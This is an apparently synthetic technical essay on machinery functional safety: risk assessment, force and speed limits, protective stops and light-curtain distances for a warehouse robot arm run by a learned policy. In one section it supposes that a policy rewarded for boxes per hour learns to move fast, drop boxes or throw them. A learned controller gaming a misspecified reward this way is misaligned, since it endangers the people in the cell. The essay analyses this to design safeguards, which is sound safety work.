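# How machinery functional safety can bound harm from learned controllers

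## Functional safety and learned controllers: the background

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on control equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs" (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2022). For example, a press that stops when someone opens its gate relies on functional safety, but a press behind a bolted steel fence does not, because the fence protects people without sensing anything or switching anything off.

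Engineers developed functional safety for machines whose programs people wrote by hand. A learned controller, or policy, is a control program whose behaviour comes from fitting to data or rewards. Suppose a warehouse uses one to run a robot arm that lifts boxes of up to 15 kg from a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet. The arm stands in a cell, a fenced area with a gate and an opening for pallets. People go in several times a shift to clear jams and remove full pallets. The engineers who trained the policy rewarded it for boxes per hour.

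### Harm, hazard, risk and the order of protective measures

Machine designers take their basic vocabulary from ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Harm means physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a swinging arm or the weight of a raised box. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazardous situation begins only when someone comes within reach of a hazard, so a hazard in an empty building does not create one.

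This notion of harm is narrower than the everyday one. ISO 12100 excludes damage to property, domestic animals and the environment, so an arm that crushes goods without hurting anyone has done no harm in this sense. Many controller failures cause only financial loss, which the standard does not address.

Under ISO 12100, a designer first defines the machine's limits: its intended use, the space it takes up, how long it will last, and how people can be expected to misuse it (for example, by climbing in through the pallet opening to avoid a longer walk). The designer then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each, judges whether that risk needs reducing, and reduces it if so. The process often takes several rounds. Importantly for learned controllers, ISO has designers assume that a hazard "will sooner or later lead to harm" if they take no protective measure, even if they cannot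 say how the harm would happen.

Protective measures come in a fixed order. The designer starts with inherently safe design, which removes or reduces the hazard by changing the machine itself, such as by fitting a weaker motor or moving the jam-prone stretch of conveyor outside the arm's reach. If that is not enough, the designer adds safeguards, which may be physical barriers or protective devices such as a light curtain, a row of light beams that gives a signal when someone breaks it. Last, the designer provides information for use, meaning signs, warnings and the manual, to address the remaining risk. An earlier version of the standard (ISO, 2003) gave the reason for this order. Measures inherent in the machine are likely to stay effective, whereas experience had shown that even well-designed safeguards fail or people bypass them, and that people do not always follow instructions.

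Functional safety belongs mostly to the middle of that order. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide, describes it as just one method of dealing with hazards and gives primary importance to design. Learned controllers add another reason to prefer design. A motor too weak to break a rib is too weak under any policy, so confirming this limit requires no knowledge of the policy.

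### Safety functions and how they fail

A safety function is a defined action that keeps the risk from one particular hazard acceptable. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) quotes IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, under which the function must "achieve or maintain a safe state" for the equipment "in respect of a specific hazardous event". ISO 12100 defines the term more loosely, as any function whose failure can immediately increase the risk, which would include a fair amount of ordinary machine control. The IEC definition is more useful here because it ties each function to an event.

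In an IEC example from process plant, a valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from bursting. An engineer can build and test that. The requirement specifies a condition, an action and a deadline, but not why the pressure rose.

A demand is any event, whatever its cause, that requires a safety function to act. For the valve, it is the pressure reaching 2.6 bar. In the box-stacking cell, a person walking in through the pallet opening is a demand, and so is a policy command that would drive the arm past its speed limit.

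The safe state is a condition of the machine in which the hazard in question is absent or acceptably small. For a robot arm this is usually standstill, but IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, warns that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the process. It also warns that a state that is safe with regard to one safety function can make a different hazardous event more likely. An arm that halts while its gripper is pressing someone against a pallet has reached standstill but keeps that person trapped.

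Safety functions can fail, and engineers classify the failures by origin. EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure* gives the usual definition of a random hardware failure, which occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A typical example is a relay contact that welds shut after years of switching. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from some cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documents. A technician can fix the welded relay by replacing it with another of the same type, but a new computer running the same faulty code will fail again when the same conditions recur.

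Engineers can collect failure rates for relays, but the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft for the third edition of IEC 61508. The standard therefore requires working methods that experience has shown to prevent mistakes.

Systematic failures are also a significant category. IEC reports a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. The exact shares deserve little weight because even the 44% represents only about fifteen incidents. Still, the most common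 primary cause was a wrong or incomplete specification, which is also how a reward goes wrong.

### How the standards fit together

ISO 12100 is the general standard for machine design, and more specific standards sit below it. "Type B" standards cover one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. "Type C" standards cover one group of machines in detail and take precedence where they differ from the general rules. IEC 61508 is outside this hierarchy and applies to electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) explains that ISO 12100 refers designers to IEC 61508 for questions about software.

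Two type B standards apply functional safety to machinery. IEC 62061 is the machinery version of IEC 61508. ISO 13849-1 does much the same job, but covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical controls as well as electrical ones (ISO, 2023). Both set grades for how dependable a safety function must be. The safety functions a given machine needs come from the risk assessment, or from the type C standard if there is one, rather than from ISO 13849-1.

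ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the application it is used in can add hazards. The second part covers the finished application and its cell. The box-stacking arm would fall under the first part on its own and under the second once it is combined with its gripper, conveyor, pallet and fence.

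### How training produces a controller

The policy in the example is a function that runs many times a second. It takes in an observation (camera images, joint angles and the state of the gripper) and returns an action, here a set of joint speeds. The action also depends on a large number of adjustable parameters, written θ, and training means finding values for them.

In reinforcement learning, the engineers write a reward, a rule that turns what happens into a number. For the arm, the reward r is 1 at each moment when a box comes to rest on the stack and 0 otherwise. The training program lets the policy act, usually in simulation to begin with, and records what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. It then adjusts θ so that actions which led to more reward than usual become more likely, and repeats this a very large number of times. The quantity it drives upwards is the expected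 total

J(θ) = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T],

where T is the number of time steps in, say, an hour's work.

Imitation learning does not use a reward. People steer the arm through the task while the system logs each observation with the human's action. The training program then picks θ so that the policy's actions are close to the human ones, often by minimising the average squared difference over the log.

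Neither method yields a document that specifies what the arm should do in each circumstance. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, contrasts this with the conventional top-down route from requirements through specification to code. A trained algorithm inherits the imperfections of its data, and its workings may be hard for people to understand. IET adds that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system operates deterministically and is safe across all its functions. Determinism is perhaps the lesser difficulty, since a policy with fixed parameters can return the same command every time it receives the same input. An assessor still has no statement of the right command for each input against which to check the policy's output.

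### A wrong objective in a working machine

A misspecified objective is a reward or training target that gives high scores to behaviour its designers did not want. The box-stacking reward is an example, as some invented figures show. Suppose the arm can work carefully, taking 6 seconds a box and dropping none, which puts 600 boxes an hour on the pallet. It can also move each box in 4.5 seconds but drop one in twenty. In an hour it then attempts 800 boxes, drops 40 and puts 760 on the pallet. The reward counts the boxes on the pallet, so training favours the faster method.

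The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for each dropped box. If the engineers subtract 3, the fast style scores 760 − 120 = 640, which is still higher than the careful style. At these speeds and this drop rate, any penalty above 4 gives the careful style the higher score. If a policy learns to drop fewer boxes at high speed, the fast style will score higher again. No version of this reward has a term for people, so a collision with someone in the cell lowers the total only through the time lost.

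Imitation learning has the same problem, because it trains the controller to match the demonstrations. Errors are averaged over the log, so a one-centimetre error beside the pallet counts the same as one beside somebody's head. If the demonstrators always worked in an empty cell, the log contains nothing about what to do when a person walks in.

The hardware works correctly throughout. The motors follow their commands, the cameras produce clear images, the computer calculates correctly, and replacing every part would not change the behaviour. By Electropedia's criterion this looks like a systematic cause, since only a change to the design will remove it. Whether it counts as a *failure* is less clear. ISO defines a malfunction as the failure of a machine to perform an intended function, and an arm that stacks 760 boxes an hour is performing its intended function well. Egawa and Mariani define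 failure more broadly, to include operation "in any way other than as required". Their definition would cover the arm if someone had written down the requirement, which should have been included in the reward.

ISO 12100 ranks a designer's priorities, with the machine's safety first, then its ability to do its job, then its usability, then its costs. A reward for boxes per hour covers only the second of these.

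### The engineer's list

An engineer who has to make the cell safe starts by asking what in it could injure someone and what action would prevent that, rather than starting with the reward. A first answer might look like this.

| Hazard | Demand | Safety function |
|---|---|---|
| The moving arm or its load strikes someone who has come in | A person opens the gate or breaks the light curtain across the pallet opening | Protective stop: bring the arm to rest before the person can reach it |
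| The arm starts up with someone inside | A command to move arrives before anyone has reset the cell | Restart interlock: hold the arm still, and monitor that it stays still, until someone outside has checked the cell and reset it |
| The arm strikes a technician who has to work beside it | The arm exceeds the speed limit for that kind of work | Speed monitoring: stop the arm |
| The arm swings a box out over the fence | The arm reaches the edge of its permitted space | Motion limit: stop the arm, with room left for braking |
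| The arm sags under its own weight | The power fails | Position holding: brakes clamp the joints |
| A box flies out of the gripper | The power fails, or a command to let go arrives while the arm is moving fast | Keep hold of the box without power, and block release above a set speed |
| The arm pins someone against the pallet | A person presses the emergency stop | Emergency stop, together with a way to push the arm clear by hand |

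Most of this is routine. Part 2 of ISO 10218 has separate headings for speed monitoring, monitored standstill, protective and emergency stops, restart interlocks, position holding and loss of power. Some hazards in the cell fit the table less well. A badly built stack can topple onto somebody after the arm has stopped, so the engineer would limit the stack height or put a barrier around the pallet.

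The rows in the table come from the arm's mass, speed and reach, and from what people do in the cell. None of them includes the reward. The engineer would need the same rows if the warehouse replaced the learned policy with a hand-written program with a misplaced decimal point. The same is true of a program written deliberately to injure people, provided it could not tamper with the safety functions. The light curtain responds to a broken beam whichever program is running the arm.

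The controller still matters at two points, however. One is the estimate of risk, which includes a probability. With a written program, an engineer can sometimes argue that the arm rarely moves fast near the gate. Nobody can argue this for a policy whose behavior may change with the next round of training, so the cautious assumption is that any motion the motors can produce will eventually occur.

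The other is whether the list is complete. For the row about the flying box, an engineer used to programmed robots would think of a power cut, but might not think of a controller that lets go in mid-swing, because no programmer would write that. A policy rewarded for speed could learn to throw the box. To catch the hazard beforehand, the engineer has to consider everything the arm is physically able to do, which is more than anyone intends it to do. IEC lists omitting a necessary safety function as a cause of systematic failure, and a learned controller gives designers more chances to make that mistake. ISO's technical report on machine learning in machinery, *Safety of machinery* (2021), applies only to systems "designed to act within specific limits".

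In the arrangement examined here, a learned policy runs the arm and conventional safety functions can overrule it. The question is which harms those functions limit regardless of the policy's commands, and which still depend on someone having specified the reward correctly.

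## Limiting force, speed and reach

A robot arm can injure someone by pushing, by striking, or by moving into a space where people thought they were safe. An engineer can cap its force, speed and reach without knowing what the learned controller will command. Some of these caps are physical properties of the machine. Others are values set in safety-rated electronics, and they hold only if the electronics work and the values are correct.

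### Physical limits

A small motor limits how hard the arm can push. If a shoulder joint produces at most 50 newton-metres of torque, it can push sideways with at most 50 newtons at the end of a one-metre arm, whatever the controller commands. Folding the arm to half that length doubles the maximum force, so the designer has to check every posture.

A weak motor protects less against impacts than against steady pushing, because it can still build up speed. A constant 50 N force accelerates a 15 kg mass from rest to 2.6 m/s over one metre, giving it 50 joules of kinetic energy. To limit impacts, the machine also needs a low top speed, and low mass helps.

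*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that Part 1 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now has a Class I for robots with an arm of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. A 10 kg mass moving at that speed has only 0.31 J of kinetic energy, about as much as a 100 g apple after a 30 cm fall. Safety functions on Class I robots need only performance level b on ISO 13849-1's scale, which runs from a (lowest) to e, while other robots need level d. A designer who keeps a robot within the Class I limits can therefore use less dependable electronics for its safety functions.

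The box-stacking arm could never qualify, because it must exert at least 147 N to hold a 15 kg box, and the limit for a sustained push on a person's chest, discussed below, is 140 N. Any arm strong enough for this job can exceed that limit, so the cell needs some other protection.

Reach can have physical limits too. A mechanical end stop is a steel block that a joint runs into at the end of its permitted range. It works under any policy, provided it can absorb the energy of a fully loaded arm at top speed. It may also have to withstand frequent impacts, since a poorly trained policy might hit it many times an hour, while a programmed robot should almost never touch it. A fence keeps people away from the arm and, if it is strong enough, also contains the arm. It doesn't protect a technician who is already inside, and a thrown box can go over it.

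### Limits in the drives

Motors strong enough to lift a box need electronic limits, which engineers often put in the drive, the unit that supplies current to the motor. IEC 61800-5-2 (2016) sets requirements for safety-related drives. Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017) explains that such drives can restrict torque, acceleration, speed, direction and position.

The best-known function is safely limited speed. The drive compares the motor's measured speed with a stored maximum and shuts the motor down if it exceeds that maximum, preferably by braking before removing power. Because the function acts on measured motion, it works even if the policy and any software that filters its commands are both wrong. Some products also have monitoring versions, which Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* describes as reporting a violation without triggering a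 reaction, so they protect people only if something else acts on the report.

Electronic limits have a few weaknesses that mechanical limits do not. The first is delay, because the safety function reacts only after the motor has passed the limit. If the arm accelerates at 5 m/s² and the drive takes 50 milliseconds to respond, the arm will be moving 0.25 m/s faster than the limit before it starts to slow.

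Each drive also measures only its own motor, but the speed at which the arm could hit a person depends on all the joints. A shoulder turning at one radian per second moves the gripper at 0.4 m/s when the arm is folded to 0.4 m, and at 1.3 m/s when it is stretched to 1.3 m. To limit the gripper's speed, a safety controller has to combine readings from every joint.

Finally, someone has to enter the limits, and may enter them incorrectly. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 calls for checksums on safety parameters. A checksum can detect changes made after an engineer approves a value, but not a mistake in the approved value itself.

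### Power and force limiting

Engineers need to know how fast a robot arm may move when people work within its reach. ISO addressed this in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which describes four ways for people and robots to share a space. One of them, power and force limiting, permits contact as long as the force and pressure stay below limits for the part of the body touched.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit step by step. Treat the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. The spring is at its shortest when both masses are moving at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v/(m_R + m_H). By then the masses have lost kinetic energy equal to

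½μv², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H),

and the spring has stored it. A spring that presses with force F stores F²/(2k). If F is the highest permitted force, then

F²/(2k) = ½μv², so v = F/√(μk).

The specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, with no bounce. Zanella and colleagues point out that the assumption does not matter, because any bounce comes after the force has peaked.

For the chest, the values in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) are a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. The 140 N is for sustained ("quasi-static") contact. For brief ("transient") impacts the specification doubles the limit everywhere except on the skull, forehead and face, which makes 280 N for the chest. It takes the robot's effective mass to be half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so 30 kg of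 moving parts and an empty gripper give 15 kg. Then

μ = (15 × 40)/(15 + 40) ≈ 10.9 kg

v = 280/√(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s,

which is less than half of normal walking pace. At the peak, the chest has given way by about 11 mm.

The formula leaves out the motors because it assumes that no outside force acts on the two masses. If the policy keeps driving the arm forward after contact, the force can rise further. The engineer therefore also needs a torque limit or a contact sensor that stops the arm. Relying on a stop assumes that stopping is safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption fails for walking robots.

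ISO 10218-2:2025 absorbed most of this material. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the main text now requires the method for power and force limiting and the measurement of contact forces and pressures. The limits for 29 body regions and the measuring procedure are in advisory annexes, while the formulas for separation distance are in a binding one. Zanella and colleagues found that the limits had not changed. The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because whether contact is safe depends on the tool, the load and the surroundings as well as the robot.

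### Where the force limits come from

The specification's pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a small metal block against 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body until it hurt. Its force limits for blunt contact have a weaker basis. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes them as preliminary estimates from unverified data in the literature.

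Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. For impacts, they swung a pendulum at the subject, a little faster each time, until the subject said stop. The pendulum weighed 6.5 or 16.5 kg, roughly the effective mass of a real arm. They propose a limit of 110 N for a blunt impact on the breastbone or chest muscle, well under half of the specification's 280 N. With 110 N in the formula, the permitted speed falls from 0.54 to 0.21 m/s. The samples were small, with 20 people for the breastbone and ten men for the chest muscle. Even so, both 95% confidence intervals (81 to 138 N and 80 to 162 N) are well below 280 N.

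Even the lower limit does not prevent pain. The proposed values are at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, as the specification's pressure limits are meant to be, so three quarters of the group would feel pain at or below them. In the fitted model for breastbone impacts, men's thresholds are about 1.7 times as high as women's. This limits the conclusions that can be drawn from all-male studies such as *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022), which tested 40 men.

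Doubling the limit for brief impacts looks about right on average. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a clinical trial, gives a typical ratio of about two. Behrens and colleagues found an average of 1.8 for blunt contact, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body and was only about 1.4 at the breastbone.

They are more critical of the Mainz pressure figures. For the abdomen, the Mainz researchers reported a peak pressure of 335 N/cm² but a force of 36 N, about a tenth of what such a pressure should involve. When Behrens and colleagues repeated the procedure on eleven people, the Mainz figures were on average 2.8 times their own results.

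Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that causes pain. In their impact tests, the average pain threshold was 91 N at the breastbone and 94 N at the chest muscle. Three times that is roughly 280 N, so an average person would start to bruise at about the specification's limit for the chest, and more sensitive people would bruise below it. This is only a rough estimate, because very little data supports the factor of three.

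### How the bound breaks

The figure of 0.54 m/s is for one part of the body, one load and one kind of contact. This table applies the formula to some other cases, with the mass of the arm's moving parts kept at 30 kg.

| Contact | Force limit (N) | Robot's effective mass (kg) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back; empty gripper | 280 | 15 | 0.54 |
| Chest, free to move back; 15 kg box | 280 | 30 | 0.43 |
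| Forehead, free to move back; empty gripper | 130 | 15 | 0.18 |
| Chest trapped against the pallet; empty gripper | 140 | 15 | 0.23 |
| Chest trapped against the pallet; 15 kg box | 140 | 30 | 0.16 |

If an engineer set the speed limit at 0.54 m/s without accounting for the box, a collision would put 351 N on a person's chest. At the same speed with an empty gripper, a collision would put 383 N on the forehead, nearly three times the force limit.

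The rows for a trapped chest follow Zanella and colleagues, who treat a body part that cannot move back as infinitely heavy and apply the limit for sustained contact. The 2016 specification is less clear. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification distinguishes the two kinds of contact in one place by whether the body part can recoil, and in another by both recoil and how long the contact lasts. If an arm pins someone for a fifth of a second and then backs off, the contact fits neither definition cleanly. Under one reading, the empty arm may move at 0.54 m/s, and under a stricter one, at 0.23 m/s.

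The robot's mass can also be hard to determine. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable manufacturer's figures for the moving parts of only one of the four commercial robots they examined. The rule of half the moving mass plus the load is crude, since the mass a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the rule is usually too cautious but permits too much speed in some postures.

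Sharp objects are a bigger problem, because the limits apply only to blunt contact. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) used pigs' feet in place of human hands. In 1,080 tests, they swung an aluminium wedge, a rough edge or a thin sheet at the feet, at a slant and at 1 to 2 m/s. The lowest energies that broke the skin were 0.78 J for the edge, 1.10 J for the sheet and 2.68 J for the wedge. An arm with an effective mass of 15 kg carries 2.2 J at 0.54 m/s, so a speed that is acceptable for a blunt blow to the chest could cut a hand if the gripper held a metal sheet. The true thresholds may be lower, because the edge cut skin even in some of the gentlest tests, and earlier experiments with head-on impacts caused injuries at less than half the energy.

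The box-stacking policy handles only boxes. A general-purpose policy, which follows requests and works with whatever objects are nearby, might pick up scissors or a pane of glass. ISO 10218-2:2025 requires the handbook to state the masses and contact areas for which the integrator designed the application, which is impossible for objects that nobody has considered. If the arm picked up a blade, the drives would keep enforcing the same speed limit without any fault.

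One remedy is a gripper that cannot hold dangerous objects. A broad suction pad will lift a cardboard box but not a knife, although it might well lift a steel sheet. Another is to assume the robot is holding the most dangerous object and limit its speed accordingly. For an effective mass of 15 kg, keeping kinetic energy below 0.78 J means keeping speed below 0.32 m/s, before any margin for head-on impacts. Neither remedy helps with harms that need little force, such as burns from a hot liquid.

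### The cost in productivity

Suppose the box-stacking arm travels two metres to the pallet and two metres back for each box. At 6 seconds a box, it averages 0.67 m/s and stacks 600 boxes an hour. If the warehouse removed the fence and held the arm to 0.43 m/s, the chest limit for a loaded arm, each box would take at least 9.3 seconds and the rate would drop below 390 an hour. If the arm might hit someone's forehead, the limit with a box would be 0.17 m/s and the rate about 150 an hour. The speed limits and stacking rates would be lower still if the arm could trap someone.

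Zanella and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg. The average speed limit would be 1.5 m/s if it were known that only a chest was within reach and that it could move back freely. Without that information, the engineer has to assume a trapped face, and the limit is 0.10 m/s. Sensors could recover much of the difference, but the speed limit would then depend on recognising people and body parts correctly.

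Padding is a simpler way to recover some speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports collision measurements for two commercial robot arms. The specification's formula allowed 0.13 m/s in one trapping scenario, but a soft skin wired to the emergency stop made 0.45 m/s possible.

For heavy or fast work, however, Hartmann and colleagues expect that keeping people and robots apart will often remain better. A fenced arm can run at full speed while its cell is empty, provided it can stop before anyone who walks in reaches it.

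## Stopping the machine in time

The fence around the box-stacking arm has two gaps, the gate and the pallet opening. At both, the engineer relies on a protective stop, a safety function that halts the arm automatically when a sensor detects somebody. The person keeps walking while the arm is stopping, so the engineer has to know how long the stop takes and place the sensor far enough away that the arm stops before the person reaches it.

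### From a broken beam to a stationary arm

Ding and colleagues divide a protective stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. In the box-stacking cell, the light curtain detects when something blocks a beam and switches off its output. A safety controller, separate from the computer that runs the policy, evaluates that output and sends a stop demand. The drives react by braking the motors. The policy may keep commanding motion throughout, but the drives no longer follow it.

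Ding and colleagues drew up a time budget for stopping a small walking robot that moves cubes in a work cell. The light curtain takes 11 milliseconds, its input module up to 10, the safety controller up to 40, the radio link up to 39 and reception on the robot up to 20. The robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill, far longer than all the electronic delays combined. They put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, but this assumes the radio link's normal delay. The link can be silent for up to 192 milliseconds before the robot triggers its own stop, which would raise the total to nearly 1.3 seconds.

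For the box-stacking arm, suppose the curtain takes 15 milliseconds, the safety controller 35 and the drives 50, and braking from a top speed of 2 m/s takes another 400. The whole stop then takes half a second.

### Three ways to stop a motor

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) explains how drives carry out each kind of stop.

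A category 0 stop removes power at once. Modern drives usually do this with "safe torque off". The drive turns the motor by switching current in rapid pulses, which produce a rotating magnetic field. Safe torque off blocks the pulses, so the motor cannot produce torque whatever speed command the policy sends. The motor then coasts, and a raised arm can sink under its own weight unless a mechanical brake holds it. High voltage may remain at the motor's terminals, so safe torque off doesn't make electrical repairs safe.

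A category 1 stop uses the motor to brake and then removes power. In one version, the drive monitors the speed as it falls and cuts the torque if braking goes wrong. In a simpler version, the drive starts braking, waits for a fixed time and then cuts the torque. Werner and colleagues warn that a braking fault can go unnoticed during this wait, and that the motor could accelerate. If the box-stacking arm sped up at 5 m/s² for 0.4 seconds instead of braking, it would travel 1.2 metres rather than 0.4 and end up moving at 4 m/s. Werner and colleagues consider the monitored version essential for sugar centrifuges, whose drums weigh tons and could break loose.

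A category 2 stop brakes the motor and leaves the power on, which preserves the arm's exact position and allows a quick restart. Because a command could still move the motor, safety depends on monitored standstill, a function that checks the motor's position and cuts the torque if the motor moves more than a set amount.

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has matching rules without the category numbers. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to its actuators. If the actuators must stay powered for operational reasons, the machine must monitor and maintain the stop. Stop controls take priority over start controls. They must also stop connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, which could include the conveyor in the box-stacking cell.

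### When power or a signal fails

The light curtain sends a "clear" signal continuously, and the safety controller stops the arm when the signal disappears, so a cut cable or a dead power supply also causes a stop. If the curtain sent a signal only when somebody broke a beam, a cut cable would leave the controller with no signal, just as an empty opening would, and the arm would keep running. Brakes work on the same principle, with a spring that clamps the joint unless the brake has power.

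A radio link also needs a timer, because messages can arrive late. Ding and colleagues tested their timer by switching off the access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its wired connection and halting the safety controller, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. This shows that the timeout works, but twelve successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as one in five.

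The Regulation makes the principle a legal requirement. If a component of a protective device fails or is missing, the machine must stop or be unable to start. Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazardous situation, and the machine must not drop or throw what it is holding. A suction gripper therefore needs some way to keep its vacuum when the pump stops.

### Staying stopped

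A light curtain detects people only while they are crossing it. Once a worker has walked through, the beams are clear again, and a policy still issuing commands would move the arm as soon as torque returned. The restart interlock on the engineer's list prevents this. The safety controller latches the stop, holding the arm still until someone outside the cell presses a reset button.

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes an accident in which a robot restarted without this protection. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a photobeam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent its signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker.

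The 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, has rules to keep people inside the cell from reaching the reset button. Resetting should only permit a restart, which then takes a separate command. But the Regulation allows machines in automatic mode to restart by themselves if this creates no hazard. Meeting that condition requires a sensor that detects people anywhere in the cell, not just at its entrance.

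Unlike a protective stop, an emergency stop needs a person to trigger it. Under the Regulation it must work in every operating mode, and the stop command must last until someone deliberately releases the button. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. The European Union also requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", because an emergency stop alone can act too late. If a bystander needs one second to notice the danger and hit the button, a box-stacking arm moving at 2 m/s travels two metres before it begins to stop. With a learned controller, bystanders may be less likely to recognise a dangerous movement because they are used to seeing the arm move in varied ways.

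### How far away to put the light curtain

ISO defines the separation distance S as the minimum distance between a protective device and the hazard zone that keeps a person from reaching the hazard before the dangerous motion ends. Let T be the time from detection to standstill and K the speed at which the person approaches. During the stop, the person covers a distance K·T. A hand may already have passed some distance C through the curtain before it triggers the stop. The curtain therefore has to stand at least

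S = K·T + C

from the hazard zone.

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives K as 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm and 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than 500 mm, the designer may use the lower one, as long as S does not fall below 500 mm. For the box-stacking cell, T is 0.5 seconds, so the higher speed gives 1,000 mm. The designer can therefore use 1,600 mm/s, which gives 800 mm before adding C.

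C depends on how closely spaced the curtain's beams are. Ding and colleagues use C = 8(d − 14), where d is the thickness in millimetres of the thinnest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30 mm, C adds 128 mm, for a total of 928 mm. With widely spaced beams, a person could put a whole arm through before blocking one, so C would have to be about the length of an arm.

The formula has a long history. According to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), ISO 13855 grew out of a European standard from 1998, and its third edition, published in November 2024, replaced one from 2010. Pilz gives the new version as

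S = K·T + D_DS + Z.

D_DS, the "reaching distance", replaces C. The designer works out how far someone could reach over, under or through the curtain and uses the largest result. Z allows for measurement errors, reflections and brakes that weaken with age. The new edition also requires designers to account for a hazard that moves towards the person after the curtain triggers.

The safe starting point for the measurement is the edge of the space that the arm can reach, including any overrun while it brakes and any box sticking out of the gripper. If the engineer measured from the area where the policy usually moves the arm, the distance would be too short whenever the policy moved the arm outside that area.

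A lock is a simpler solution for the gate. Where people could reach the danger before it ends, the Regulation requires one that keeps the gate shut until the risk of injury is over, so their approach speed no longer matters. The pallet opening cannot have such a lock if it has to stay open for pallets.

### Slowing down as people approach

A fixed light curtain stops the arm whenever somebody crosses it, even if the arm is at the far end of the cell. Speed and separation monitoring is one of the four methods in ISO/TS 15066:2016. It continuously measures the distance between the arm and the person, and requires the arm to slow down or stop if that distance gets too short. ISO 10218-2:2025 includes the method and, as Hartmann and colleagues note, links it more explicitly to functional safety requirements than the 2016 specification did.

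The arm's own movement now enters the calculation. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* uses a version of the formula in which the person approaches at speed v_h and the arm moves towards the person at v_r. During the reaction time T_r, both keep moving at full speed. During the braking time T_s, the person keeps walking while the arm slows to zero, averaging half its initial speed. The required distance is

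S = (v_h + v_r)·T_r + (v_h + v_r/2)·T_s + C + Z,

where Z now covers uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot.

For the box-stacking arm, T_r is 0.1 seconds and braking slows it by 5 m/s every second. This table leaves out C and Z.

| Arm speed (m/s) | Braking time (s) | Person moves (m) | Arm moves (m) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
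| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Halving the speed from 2 to 1 m/s roughly halves the distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a cell that uses this. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at normal speed while both are empty, scales its speed with the person's distance when someone is in the warning field, and makes a monitored stop when the person enters the protective field.

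The distances in the table may be too short for a learned controller, because it might speed up just after the person appears. Suppose the arm is moving at 1 m/s and the policy accelerates it at 5 m/s² until the brakes engage. The arm reaches 1.5 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to brake, and needs 0.99 m of separation instead of 0.68 m. The engineer has to either allow for this acceleration or base the distance on a speed limit that the drives enforce. OSHA likewise advises using a safety function to monitor speed when safety depends on a reduced speed.

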